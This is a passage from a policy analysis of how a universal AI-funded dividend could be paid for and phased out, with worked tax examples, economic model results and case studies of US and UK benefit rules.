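A shop assistant on $20,000 gets $12,000 in the first country and pays $6,000 in tax. In the second she gets $6,000 and pays nothing. Either way she has $26,000 and keeps 70 cents of the next dollar, and her participation tax rate is 30%. The cut-off scheme leaves her with $32,000, but at the edge of a $12,000 cliff. (That column leaves out the tax that would pay for the scheme, which could be fairly low because few people receive anything.)

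A universal payment therefore has no phase-out of its own, but a tax on wages can reduce the gain from work just as a phase-out does. That gain is larger than under the negative income tax only if some of the money comes from a source other than the wage tax, as in the last column.

The source of the money also determines why people might work less. For a man on $40,000, the wage-funded dividend has only a substitution effect, and a dividend funded from elsewhere has only an income effect. Burtless's average elasticities for husbands in the 1970s trials imply that he would work about 2.7% less with the wage-funded dividend and 3.3% less with the other. Protecting the reward for work may not lead to more work, but it avoids the waste that a substitution effect causes.

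The government could also exempt low earners from the new tax, so that someone taking a first job keeps everything she earns, but higher earners would then have to pay more. In a country of five adults who earn $0, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and whose dividends cost $60,000 in total, a 30% tax on all earnings would cover the cost. If the government taxed only earnings above $40,000, it would have just $60,000 to tax, so the rate would have to be 100%. Real countries have some very high earners, so the rate would be lower than that, but it would still be higher than if all earnings were taxed.

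The two schemes can still differ in practice. A universal payment does not have to be adjusted when someone loses her job. Workers might also react differently to a payslip deduction than to a shrinking dividend, even if both cost them the same.

### Gross cost and net cost

The five dividends have a gross cost of $60,000. After tax, only two people gain. The person with no earnings is $12,000 better off, and the one earning $20,000 is $6,000 better off. The net cost is therefore $18,000, which the two highest earners pay. The other $42,000 goes to people who pay it back in tax. Under the equivalent negative income tax, the government would report spending only $18,000.

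Opponents of universal payments usually quote the gross cost, and supporters usually quote the net cost. Neither figure measures the effect on work incentives, because all five people face the same 30% rate under both schemes.

In the United States, paying $12,000 a year to everyone aged 16 to 79, about 80% of the population, would cost roughly $3.3 trillion gross. GDP per person is now around $90,000, so this is about 11% of GDP. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts personal income at about 80% of GDP. A flat tax on all personal income would need a rate of about 13% to pay for the dividend, if nobody changed their behaviour. A tax on wages alone would need a higher rate.

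The tax that pays for the dividend would be added to existing taxes. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a single flat tax on personal income would need a rate of about 31% to raise everything the US now collects in tax, so the combined rate would be about 44%. The single parent who faces a 65% effective marginal tax rate would face about 78%. She would still be much better off overall, since the new tax on earnings of $20,000 is only about $2,700.

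The net cost depends heavily on the tax rate. Karl Widerquist estimated in 2017 that paying $12,000 to each adult and $6,000 to each child would cost $3.4 trillion gross but only $539 billion net. He assumed a 50% tax rate, under which a single adult stops gaining once they earn $24,000. A lower rate would leave more people better off and raise the net cost. So a small net cost can mean that the scheme quickly takes back the payment from people on low wages.

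### Taxing rent without discouraging investment

An AI dividend could avoid this problem if the profits from AI paid for it, but some taxes on profit can discourage investment. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build and investors require at least 8% a year, or $80 million, which is the normal return. If the data centre earns $200 million a year, the other $120 million is economic rent. A 50% tax on the rent takes $60 million and leaves $140 million, so investors still want to build it.

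Suppose another data centre would cost the same and earn $100 million a year. A 50% tax on its whole profit would leave $50 million, a 5% return, and nobody would build it. A 50% tax on its rent would take $10 million and leave $90 million, so it would be built. This is why Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rent heavily where governments can identify it, and advise against taxing the normal return in today's economy.

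A tax on the normal return also discourages saving. If someone saves $1,000 at 5% for 30 years, it grows to about $4,320. A 40% tax on each year's return cuts the return to 3% and the final sum to about $2,430, 44% less than without the tax. If people save and invest less, workers have less equipment and earn lower wages, so they bear part of the cost even though the tax isn't on their pay. Economists disagree about how much weight to give this. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, for example, recommended in 2011 that governments tax income from capital without exempting the normal return.

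A cash-flow tax is one way to tax rent alone. The company deducts the full $1 billion in the year it spends it. At a 50% rate, this lowers its tax by $500 million, so the owners have in effect put in only $500 million. The government then takes half of each year's earnings. A project that would have earned 10% without the tax still earns 10% on the owners' smaller stake, and one that would have earned exactly 8% still earns 8%. The company cannot also deduct interest on its loans, because it would then get relief twice for the same investment.

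For this to work, a company that makes a loss must get a refund, which Korinek and Lockwood say is difficult to put into practice. Without refunds, a tax on "excess" profit can reduce the reward for taking risks. Suppose ten AI laboratories spend $1 billion each, nine fail, and the tenth ends up worth $10 billion. The winner seems to have made $9 billion in rent, but together the ten have only recovered what they spent. If the government takes half of the winner's $9 billion and refunds nothing to the losers, such bets lose money on average, and fewer companies will make them. A surprise tax cannot undo investments already made, but later investors will expect similar taxes.

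Ordinary corporate tax can come close to a rent tax if companies can deduct interest and the wear on their equipment, as Korinek and Lockwood explain in a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026). They list unimproved land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits as possible sources of rent in an AI economy. They also warn that taxing rent from fixed resources such as land can raise only limited revenue today. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the research.

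### Consumption taxes and public shares

A tax on AI services could fall on investment, such as data centres and robots, or on consumer spending, such as payments for a chatbot or a robot cleaner. Korinek and Lockwood prefer the second, a consumption tax, while people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces.

Consumption taxes do not protect the reward for work, though. If shoppers pay 43% on top of every price, a worker who earns $100 can buy goods worth only $70 before tax, the same as with a 30% tax on her wage. In general:

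equivalent wage tax rate = consumption tax rate / (1 + consumption tax rate)

A consumption tax also falls on people who already own wealth, because they pay it when they spend their savings. It can therefore raise the same revenue as a wage tax while reducing the reward for work by less. But it also reduces what the dividend can buy. At that rate, $12,000 buys only goods priced at $8,400 before tax.

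The government could instead own part of the AI industry. If a public fund buys shares, it receives the same return as other shareholders, and the company has as much reason to invest as before. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a way to share the gains without distorting investment. It also works as insurance, because the fund earns little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI takes over much of the economy.

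But the fund needs money to buy the shares. If the government raises it by taxing wages, the reward for work falls years before the first dividend arrives. The share price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the fund makes an unusual gain only if AI companies do better than that. The government could instead take shares without paying, which amounts to a one-off levy on wealth. In theory, an unexpected levy that was never repeated would not discourage anyone, but investors have little reason to believe a promise not to repeat it.

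### What else the money could do

Even if AI rent costs nothing to collect, the government could use it for something other than a dividend. Suppose the five adults already pay a 30% tax on their wages to fund public services, and the government then receives $60,000 of AI rent. It could pay each adult $12,000 or abolish the wage tax.

| Yearly earnings | Gain from the dividend | Gain from the tax cut | Difference |
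|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | −$6,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

The differences between the dividend and the tax cut equal the gains and losses from a dividend funded by a 30% wage tax. With the dividend, workers still keep 70 cents of each extra dollar they earn, while with the tax cut they would keep all of it. A rent-funded dividend leaves work incentives no worse than before, but using the rent to cut the wage tax could improve them.

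This is a reason to count the cost, but not always to choose the tax cut, which gives nothing to people with no earnings and the most to the highest earners. A government could also split the money between a smaller dividend and a tax cut for low earners. If wages shrink as a share of the economy, the comparison with a tax cut matters less because there is less wage tax to cut.

### What economic models predict

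No rich country has paid a large universal income over several decades, so economists simulate one. They build a model population, match it to real data on earnings and wealth, and estimate how people would respond to the payment and the tax. The Jain Family Institute's *A Critical Review of Macroeconomic Models for Guaranteed Income* (2022) compares six such models, which cover different ways to raise the money.

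Daruich and Fernández's *Universal Basic Income* (2022, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024) has some of the most pessimistic results in this literature. In its model, people choose whether to go to college, how much to work and save, and how much to spend on their children's skills. Everyone aged 16 to 79 gets $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, or about $12,000 in 2020 prices, on top of existing benefits. A higher tax on wages pays for it.

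The average marginal tax rate on wages rises by 28.6 percentage points immediately and by another 6.1 points over time. In the long run, GDP is 19.9% lower and the capital stock is 26.9% lower. Income inequality falls by about half, but only 26.5% of adults are better off with the scheme.

Daruich and Fernández also separated the effects of the payment from those of the tax. In the table, welfare is the percentage change in lifetime consumption that would leave people as well off as the policy does.

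| Who receives the payment and who pays | Hours worked | Welfare of adults | Welfare of those who come after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation receives it, nobody pays | −9.6% | +27.3% | +8.4% |
| One generation receives it and pays for it | −17.1% | −4.0% | −5.7% |
| Everyone receives it, and a wage tax pays | −21.3% | −6.0% | −22.3% |

Even when recipients don't pay for the dividend, their hours fall by nearly a tenth because they are richer. When they fund it through a tax on their own wages, hours fall by almost twice as much and they end up worse off. Daruich and Fernández note that this second case overstates the burden, because one generation pays the whole tax instead of sharing it with older and younger workers.

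For a very small payment, the split between the dividend's effect and the tax's effect is different. If everyone in one generation receives $100 a year and pays for it through extra tax, hours fall by about 0.15%. If they pay the tax and get nothing back, hours hardly change. The tax still discourages work (the substitution effect), but in this model it also makes people poorer, which pushes them to work more (the income effect), and the two nearly cancel out. The dividend gives the money back, which removes the pressure to work more.

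Much of the long-run loss comes from lower saving. Daruich told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that higher taxes reduce the return on investment, and that people with a guaranteed income have less need to save for emergencies. Capital then shrinks, wages fall, and the government must raise tax rates again. When the researchers held the capital stock and the interest rate fixed, adults gained 2.4% and the loss for later generations shrank from 22.3% to 4.2%. The result depends on how much a country relies on its own citizens' savings and how strongly those savings respond.

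Two other assumptions raise the estimated losses. The model is based on the economy of about 2000, when the payment equalled 18% of GDP. The same share of GDP would be about $20,000 per adult today, so the results overstate what a $12,000 dividend would do. Daruich and Fernández also assumed that workers are fairly responsive, reacting to lottery prizes about as much as American winners do. With less responsive workers, the loss falls to 2.1% for adults and 11.7% in the long run.

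The result reverses when a consumption tax pays for the dividend, and all generations gain on average. But Daruich and Fernández found that the gain came from relying less on wage taxes, and that it would be larger if the government raised the consumption tax and paid no dividend. This is the same opportunity cost as in the five-adult example, but in a full model of the economy. André Luduvice also found a welfare gain from $1,000 a month funded by a consumption tax, though people worked less (*The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*).

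In *Rethinking the Welfare State*, Guner, Kaygusuz and Ventura (2023) replaced existing benefits with an equal payment. Their model includes single and married people, children, childcare costs and the main US tax credits and benefits, but not health insurance. They searched for the payment that would be best for someone about to enter the economy without knowing her place in it.

The best universal payment was $3,140 a year per person in 2019 dollars, or $12,550 for a family of four. It still left people 1.3% worse off than under the current system. Given the US population at the time, it would have cost about 4.8% of GDP, nearly twice the 2.5% spent on existing programmes. A mother of two would receive only $9,420, or roughly $12,000 in 2026 prices, while the single mother in the 2026 example gets more than $14,000 from food assistance and tax credits when she earns $30,000. Equal payments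 spread the money over many people who now get little or nothing.

Guner and his colleagues then replaced the progressive income tax as well, with one flat rate for everybody. The flat rate discouraged work less, so the economy grew and could fund a larger payment. The best payment rose to $4,700 per person, people were 0.2% better off than under the current system, and 68.2% of new entrants preferred it. An equal payment without the tax change had left people slightly worse off. Guner and his colleagues call the scheme a negative income tax, but it is algebraically the same as an equal payment to everyone with a flat tax.

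The results are hard to compare directly because Daruich and Fernández add a large payment to existing benefits, while Guner and colleagues replace those benefits with a smaller payment. The 0.2% gain is also too small to be a strong argument for a reform of that size. Both studies still suggest that, under a tax system like America's, a dividend funded by higher taxes on work is likely to make people worse off on average.

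### If AI rent pays

Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein argued in 2019 that a universal income would send a larger share of its money to childless and middle-income households than existing programmes do. They added that a universal income large enough to help poor families more than those programmes do would be extremely expensive. Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad objected the same year that the money would be poorly targeted and would do little about the causes of low pay, such as a lack of skills.

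Paying for the dividend with AI rent would weaken the objection about cost, since the government would not need to raise wage taxes. The first row of the Daruich and Fernández table would then be a better guide to hours than the last, although its welfare gain is too high because somebody would otherwise have owned the rent. The objection about targeting would remain, because the government could have spent each $12,000 that goes to someone earning $80,000 on a poorer family, a school or a tax cut. A new source of money would also not settle the long-run effects, which Hoynes and Rothstein considered the main open question.

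The rent also has to be large enough. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculated when AI could pay for a universal income worth 11% of GDP without new taxes, even if it created no new jobs. His answer was that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. If the public share of income from AI capital rose from 15% to about 33%, three times would be enough. His budget condition is:

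public share × (1 − operating costs) × AI capital's share of GDP = cost of the payment as a share of GDP

If operating costs were zero, AI capital would have to earn about 73% of GDP with a public share of 15%, or a third of GDP with a share of 33%. Even the lower figure is roughly what all capital earns today.

The calculation is also optimistic about the tax. Nayebi assumes people save a fixed share of income, so in the model the government can take a third of AI profits without reducing investment. He also counts all income from AI capital as rent, including the normal return that investors need. Growiec and colleagues favour a universal income funded by taxes on capital, but they deliberately leave saving decisions out of their framework, so it also cannot show how much investment such a tax would deter.

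Nayebi finds that a universal income is easier to fund if a few firms dominate AI, because they earn more rent. But monopoly profits come partly from higher prices, so a dividend would give customers back some of what they had overpaid. If regulators forced prices down instead, people would gain directly and there would be less rent to share.

AI rent may cover only part of a dividend, in which case wages have to supply the rest:

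wage tax rate = (dividend − rent per adult) / average earnings per adult

In the five-adult country, average earnings are $40,000. If AI rent comes to $3,000 per adult, a $12,000 dividend needs a 22.5% tax on wages instead of 30%, while a $3,000 dividend needs none.

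## When is a phase-out worth having, and how can it avoid a cliff?

With $3,000 of AI rent per adult, the five-adult country has $15,000 to give away without taxing wages. An equal share would give the person with no earnings about a fifth of the US poverty line for someone living alone. A phase-out could pay that person several times as much at the same total cost, because less of the money would go to high earners.

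### One pot, shared four ways

The table divides the $15,000 equally and then with three different tapers, assuming that nobody changes how much they earn.

| Yearly earnings | Equal share | 10% taper | 20% taper | 50% taper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,000 | $6,750 | $9,000 | $12,500 |
| $20,000 | $3,000 | $4,750 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $40,000 | $3,000 | $2,750 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | $750 | $0 | $0 |
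| $80,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Break-even income | None | $67,500 | $45,000 | $25,000 |
| Marginal rate added below break-even | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

With the 20% taper, the person with no earnings gets three times an equal share, which is more than half the poverty line, and the person earning $20,000 gets $2,000 more than an equal share. But the three lowest earners keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn. The country could get the same result by paying everyone $9,000 and taxing the first $45,000 of each person's earnings at 20%.

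A steeper taper does not help everyone on low pay. At 50%, the person on $20,000 gets less than an equal share, and someone out of work who takes a $20,000 job gives up $10,000 of dividend. Larger payments to the poorest also have a larger income effect. *The unintended effects of universalizing social pensions* (2026), a study of Mexico's state pension, predicts that a payment reduces work most among poor people, because it is a larger share of their income. If people earn less, the tapered payments grow and $15,000 no longer covers them.

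The case for a phase-out weakens as the money available for dividends grows. An equal dividend of $12,000 per adult would already bring someone with no earnings to three-quarters of the poverty line.

### Fewer hours or no job

The damage a taper does depends on how people respond to it. Some may cut their hours, while others may stop working or never start. Saez (2002), in *Optimal Income Transfer Programs*, calculated the best schedule of taxes and payments for each kind of response.

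Suppose people choose only whether to work, and the government raises the tax on one low-paid job by a dollar. It collects a dollar from everyone who stays in the job, but those workers are a dollar poorer and a few of them quit. Each worker who quits costs the government the tax she was paying plus the guarantee she now receives. Under the best schedule, these gains and losses cancel out:

(T − T₀) / (c − c₀) = (1 − g) / η

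T is a worker's tax minus the payments she receives, and T₀ is the same difference for someone out of work. T − T₀ is the extra tax she pays plus the payments she loses by taking the job. Her income after tax and payments is c if she works and c₀ if she doesn't. The participation elasticity, η, is the percentage change in the number of workers when the gain from working changes by 1%. The welfare weight, g, is the value the government places on an extra dollar for these workers, compared with a dollar in its own budget.

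If g is above 1, a low-paid worker should receive more support than someone with no job. With g at 1.1 and η at 0.5, a worker earning $10,000 should receive $2,500 more. At higher pay, g falls below 1 and support should shrink. With g at 0.8 and η still at 0.5, someone who takes a $30,000 job should lose about $8,600 of those earnings to tax and reduced payments, a participation tax rate of 29%.

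The answer changes if workers also adjust their hours. A bigger payment to people earning $10,000 then gives people earning $15,000 a reason to work less and qualify for it. If people respond only by changing their hours, the best schedule is a large guarantee that tapers steeply from the first dollar earned.

Saez used US earnings data for 1996 to simulate mixtures of the two responses. The amounts below are in 1996 dollars, and prices have roughly doubled since.

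| Participation elasticity | Guarantee | Marginal rate on the lowest earnings | Marginal rate further up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody enters or leaves work) | $9,900 | 83% up to $6,000 | 67% from $6,000 to $15,000 |
| 0.5 | $7,300 | About 10% up to $4,000 | About 60% from $4,000 to $15,000 |
| 1 | $4,500 | −8% up to $6,000 | 51% from $6,000 to $15,000 |

Saez considered the middle row plausible, and several later findings at least partly fit it. American employees do not cluster at the income where the earned income credit starts to shrink, and most of the fall in work in the Texas and Illinois trial came from people without a job. But Finland's basic income trial greatly reduced the participation tax rate, with little effect on employment. Saez also relied on studies that credited the earned income credit with drawing single mothers into work. Henrik Kleven later argued in *The EITC and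 the Extensive Margin* (2024) that welfare reform and a strong economy explain much of the rise in their employment. A lower participation elasticity would favour a larger guarantee and an earlier taper.

The middle row implies that a dividend's taper should leave the pay from a first or part-time job almost untouched. The taper should also take account of existing ones. Saez estimated that American single parents in the 1990s faced rates of around 20% on their first $9,000 of earnings and 70% on the next $9,000, which is close to his best schedule. A dividend that tapered over the same income range would push their rates well above that schedule. Under 2026 rules, the single mother's earned income credit runs out just below $59,000, so a dividend taper that starts there would not overlap with it.

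Workers without children get few benefits, and Saez said his model cannot justify this gap. A dividend that shrinks only at higher pay would help fill it.

### People who never claim

The five-adult example assumes that every payment reaches the right person at no cost. In practice, many eligible people never claim. Britain's Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poor pensioners. According to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Mail 660,000 Pension Credit Leaflets in Seven Areas* (2026), 62% of eligible families claimed it in the year to March 2024. Up to 910,000 others missed out on roughly £2,600 each.

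Child Benefit, a British payment to parents, shows what can happen when a government adds an income test to a universal payment. Ghelani (2026), who runs the benefits consultancy Policy in Practice, reports that at least 95% of families claimed it before 2013, when it was still universal. The government then began to recover it from higher earners through a tax charge, and one in three new parents now does not claim in the baby's first year. Fewer than a third lose money, because some of those parents earn enough that they would have to repay all of it, and others claim later.

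Means-tested programs can reach most eligible people. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs American food assistance, estimates that 88% of eligible people received it in the 2022 fiscal year, when pandemic rules had made it more generous. Nearly all eligible households below the poverty line took part, compared with about half of those above it. Because of the taper, households with higher incomes qualify for less, so many may decide the forms are not worth the trouble.

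Shame may also keep people from claiming, but it is hard to separate from confusion and paperwork. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli tried to do so in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), working with the US tax office to send different letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed their earned income credit. Simpler letters and a clear statement of the amount available led more people to claim, while messages meant to reduce stigma did not. Automatic payment removes both the paperwork and any shame in applying.

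Means tests also produce more mistakes. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, checks a sample of claims every year. According to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), overpayments made up 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit in 2025–26, or £6.7 billion. They made up 0.2% of spending on the State Pension, which depends on a person's contribution record, not their income. About 37% of Pension Credit claims were wrong, compared with 7% of State Pension claims.

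The largest sources of Universal Credit fraud were undeclared earnings, partners and savings, none of which affect an equal payment. Universal Credit also covers rent and childcare, which cause further errors, so an income test alone would probably produce a lower rate of fraud and error. The government recovers some overpayments from claimants (£0.6 billion in 2025–26), so people on low incomes have to repay money they have often already spent.

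### A payment that vanished within $5,000

In March 2021 Congress approved a third pandemic payment of $1,400 for each adult and dependent. Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and Direct Payments* (2021) sets out the income ranges over which it shrank to nothing: $75,000 to $80,000 for a single person and $150,000 to $160,000 for most married couples. The ranges were the same whatever the size of the payment, so larger families lost theirs faster:

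single person: $1,400 / $5,000 = 28%
couple with three children: $7,000 / $10,000 = 70%

Both households also paid 22% in federal income tax on an extra dollar, and most workers paid 7.65% in payroll tax. The single person's combined rate was nearly 58%, and the couple's was nearly 100%. A temporary increase in the child tax credit also began to shrink at $150,000, which raised the couple's rate to about 105%. A couple who earned an extra $10,000 inside the range could end up slightly poorer.

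The steep taper saved little money. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Recovery Rebates in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 (Senate Version)* estimated that the payments would cost $416 billion and reach 90% of families. An earlier House version extended the phase-out ranges to $100,000 for single people and $200,000 for couples, which would have lowered the two rates to 5.6% and 14%. Penn Wharton estimated that the House version would cost $428 billion and reach 93% of families. Congress therefore saved about 3% of the cost by making the taper up to five times as steep.

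Even the income limit as a whole saved little. Paying $1,400 to all 332 million Americans would have cost about $465 billion, so excluding high earners saved at most a tenth of that.

The steep taper probably did little to discourage work in 2021. The tax office generally based the payments on 2019 or 2020 income, which people could no longer change. A family whose income rose in 2021 did not have to repay anything, though one whose income fell could claim the difference on its next tax return. An annual dividend with the same phase-out ranges would discourage work more, because people could plan their earnings around them.

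The two earlier pandemic payments had a better design. They shrank by 5 cents for each dollar of income above the threshold, whatever the size of the family. At that rate, a $7,000 payment would reach zero at $140,000 above the threshold.

### Britain's Winter Fuel Payment

Britain used three different designs for the Winter Fuel Payment in three successive winters. The payment is £200 a year for a pensioner household, or £300 if someone in it is 80 or over, and until 2024 nearly every pensioner received it automatically. In July 2024 the government restricted it to people on Pension Credit or another means-tested benefit, and about 10 million pensioners lost it.

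Under the new rule, people who did not claim Pension Credit also lost the winter payment, and the government hoped more of them would apply. DWP's *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2025) records 320,300 applications in the following year, a rise of 44%. Successful claims rose by 57,200, according to Workplace Journal's *Pension Credit claims up 46% after winter fuel payment rule change* (2025). That is about 6% of the eligible families who had not been claiming. The extra applications also caused delays, and about 85,600 claims were waiting for a decision in December 2024.

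In June 2025 the government changed course. It now pays all pensioners automatically and takes the whole payment back through the tax system from anyone with an income above £35,000. About 2.2 million people are above the limit, according to *Winter Fuel Payments charge* (2025), a policy paper from HMRC, the tax authority. For most of them, HMRC deducts about £17 a month from their pay or pension. The paper puts the setup cost at £10.4 million, less than £5 for each person affected.

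In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords questioned whether it was efficient to send people money and then take it back. The minister, Baroness Sherlock, replied that a means test before payment would require major changes to the department's systems and delay payments (UK Parliament, *Winter Fuel Payment*, 2026).

The £35,000 limit creates a small cliff. A pensioner who pays 20% income tax and goes a pound over it needs another £250 of income to make up for the lost £200. If a $12,000 dividend were withdrawn the same way, a worker who keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar and went just over the limit would have to earn about $17,000 more to make up the loss. The government could have avoided the cliff by collecting 10 pence for each pound above £35,000, which would recover the full £200 by an income of £37,000.

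Child Benefit already has a taper of this kind. HMRC explains that since April 2024 parents have repaid 1% of the benefit for every £200 of income between £60,000 and £80,000. LITRG, a British tax advice group, gives the example of a father on £65,000 who repays £787 of his family's £3,148. That adds about 16 percentage points to his marginal rate, on top of 42% in income tax and national insurance. There is no cliff, but parents have to arrange the repayment themselves. A service introduced in October 2025 lets them pay through their wages, but fewer than one in ten eligible families had signed up, according to MoneyWeek's *Thousands of families hit by Child Benefit tax charge*.

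The government kept the Child Benefit threshold at £50,000 from 2013 to 2024, while pay and prices rose. If a dividend's phase-out had a fixed threshold, it would likewise affect people further down the pay scale each year, so the threshold should rise by law in line with average earnings.

Both British charges depend on one person's income, so a pensioner couple with £34,000 each keep their winter payment while a widow on £36,000 loses hers. A test of household income would be fairer, but it would taper the payment from the first dollar a second earner makes. Saez noted this conflict and cited evidence that wives' decisions about whether to work are very sensitive to financial incentives. That favours an individual test for a dividend, even though some of the money would go to people with rich partners.

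### Rules for a dividend's taper

A long taper does less harm than a short one. By economists' usual approximation, the waste from a marginal tax rate grows with the square of the rate. Suppose a dividend of D dollars shrinks to nothing over an income range of L dollars, where people already face a marginal rate of τ. The taper raises their rate to τ + D/L. If there are n people for each dollar of the range, the extra waste is proportional to:

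n × L × [(τ + D/L)² − τ²] = n × (2τD + D²/L)

For a family losing $7,000 and already facing a 30% rate, stretching the phase-out range from $10,000 to $50,000 reduces the waste by 43%. The first part of the waste, 2τD, is the same at any length. It shrinks only if the phase-out covers incomes where there are few people (a small n) or existing rates are low (a small τ).

These aims conflict with saving money. Few people earn more than $150,000, so a taper there affects few workers but saves little, as in 2021. A taper between $20,000 and $40,000 would save far more, but many people earn that much and other benefits are already shrinking there. For a small dividend, a long and gentle taper above that range is a reasonable compromise. A $3,000 payment that fell by 5 cents for each dollar earned above $59,000 would reach zero at $119,000. It would add only 5 points to anyone's marginal rate.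 But most workers would get the full amount, so the guarantee could not be much higher than an equal share.

If the dividend has to phase out at lower incomes, a single taper for all programmes is better than several overlapping ones. Suppose a family receives a $6,000 dividend with a 20% taper and $6,000 of food aid with a 30% taper. It loses 50 cents of each extra dollar up to $20,000 and 20 cents from there to $30,000. With a combined payment of $12,000 and one 40% taper, support would also end at $30,000, but the family would never lose more than 40 cents of an extra dollar. The combined payment would cost more, because a family on $20,000 would receive $4,000 instead of $2,000. Britain combined several benefits under one taper in Universal Credit, but left council tax support outside it.

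Merging programmes takes years, and in the United States the states run many of the benefits. Capping the combined rate at which benefits are withdrawn would protect people sooner. With a cap of 60%, the single parent's dividend would not shrink while she was already losing 65 cents of each extra dollar to other tapers. It would start to shrink once those tapers had ended, so she would keep the full dividend up to a higher income, which would cost the government more. The tax office would need to know which benefits she receives.

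A weaker version would apply the taper to what people have left after taxes and other benefits. The single parent keeps 35 cents of an extra dollar, so a 20% taper would take 7 cents, and her marginal rate would be 72% instead of 85%. This keeps the combined rate below 100%, but Britain's old system worked partly in this way and still produced a rate of 96%, so it can't replace a cap.

Finally, the government should pay everyone first and recover the money through annual income tax, with automatic deductions from wages during the year so that people on higher pay don't face a large bill at the end. Someone who loses her job in March then keeps receiving the dividend without applying, and the tax office settles the exact amount once it knows her income for the year. This system could miss people who do not file a tax return, many of whom earn too little to have to. For the 2021 payment, Congress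 let the tax office use other government records to reach them, and a permanent dividend would need a register that includes them from the start.

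## What happens when existing benefits count the dividend as income?

Agencies that run programmes for people on low incomes may count a universal dividend as income or savings and reduce the benefits they pay. Someone earning $80,000 would lose only the income tax on the dividend, while someone with no earnings could lose nearly all of it.

### How four programmes would treat a yearly payment

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays people with very little money who are disabled, blind or at least 65. The maximum in 2026 is $994 a month for one person and $1,491 for a couple, according to the Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Benefits* (2026). The agency subtracts a person's other income from the maximum. It ignores the first $85 of monthly wages and half of the rest, but it usually ignores only $20 a month of income that doesn't come from work.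 Beyond these amounts, each dollar of dividend reduces SSI by a dollar, twice as much as a dollar of wages does.

SSI recipients also lose the whole payment if their savings and other countable assets exceed $2,000, or $3,000 for a couple. Their home and usually one car don't count.

SSI does not count some payments as income, including aid that a state funds entirely and gives on the basis of need (Social Security Administration, *Overview of Unearned Income Exclusions*, 2024). A state dividend paid only to poor people could therefore leave SSI benefits unchanged, while the same dividend paid to everyone would reduce them.

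Food assistance treats regular and one-off payments differently. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Income and deductions*, list dividends and payments from government programmes as income, so a dividend that arrives every year is income. They treat a lump sum that won't recur as savings, which matters only if the household exceeds an asset limit. Alaska's school meals programme makes the same distinction. In a 2024 memo, Northey (*2024 Permanent Fund Dividend*) told schools to count $1,404 of that year's $1,702 payment as income and exclude the rest, which was a one-off energy payment.

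A dollar of dividend also reduces food assistance by more than a dollar of pay. The benefit equals a maximum amount minus 30% of net income, which is income after certain deductions. One deduction covers housing costs above half of a household's income, so it shrinks by 50 cents when income rises by a dollar. The rules also ignore 20% of wages, but none of a dividend:

loss per dollar of dividend = 0.30 × (1 + 0.50) = 45 cents
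loss per dollar of wages = 0.80 × 45 cents = 36 cents

Medicaid has two sets of rules. Most adults under 65 qualify based on taxable income, with no limit on savings, so a taxable dividend would count. If the single mother in the 2026 example earned $37,000, a $1,045 dividend paid in monthly instalments would take her past the limit of about $37,700. Replacing her Medicaid with a subsidised private plan would cost about $1,420 a year, leaving her $375 worse off. In most states, people on SSI get Medicaid automatically, so anyone who loses SSI may also have to requalify for health cover.

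Tenants with federal housing vouchers usually pay about 30% of their income in rent, so a dividend of $1,045 would raise their rent by about $314 a year. Alaska's state housing agency, AHFC, counts the full dividend of every household member, even when another agency has taken part of it to settle a debt, according to its *Annual Income Determination* (2026). A family with both a voucher and food assistance could lose 30 cents of each dollar to higher rent and another 30 cents in food aid, because its rent is usually too low to qualify for the food program's housing deduction. It would keep about $418 of the $1,045.

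### What is left of $1,045

Suppose every adult receives $1,045 a year, close to the $1,000 that Alaska paid in 2025. Two of the recipients are a disabled woman who lives alone on SSI with no other income and the single mother from the 2026 example.

If the disabled woman gets the money all at once, her SSI for that month falls to almost nothing. The Social Security Administration's *Infrequent or Irregular Income Exclusion* (2023) allows staff to ignore the first $60 of such a payment, on top of the usual $20. That leaves $965 to subtract from $994, so she receives $29 of SSI and is $80 better off over the year. But under the agency's instructions for Alaska, the full dividend counts. Without the $60 exclusion, she would lose all $994 and gain only $51. Either way, she loses more than nine-tenths of her dividend through reduced SSI.

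If an SSI recipient gets the dividend in monthly payments of about $87, the $20 exclusion applies every month. The agency subtracts about $67 a month from her benefit, and she keeps $240 over the year. Many people on SSI would keep nothing, because they also receive a small Social Security pension that already uses up the $20. Four quarterly payments could be best for the first recipient, because the $60 exclusion applies once a quarter. She would keep $320 if the agency allowed it.

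The mother earns $30,000 and receives $399 a month in food assistance. If the $1,045 dividend came as a single payment, it would put her over the income limit for that month, so she would lose $399 in assistance and gain $646 overall. With monthly payments, she would stay under the limit but lose 45 cents of assistance for each dollar of the dividend, for an overall gain of about $575. If she earned $34,000, monthly payments would raise her yearly income to $35,045, above the limit of about $34,650, and she would lose all $3,350 of her yearly food assistance.

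| How the $1,045 arrives | Disabled woman on SSI | Mother earning $30,000 | Mother earning $34,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $51 to $80 | $646 | $766 |
| Monthly | $240 | $575 | −$2,305 |
| Either way, with an income disregard | $1,045 | $1,045 | $1,045 |

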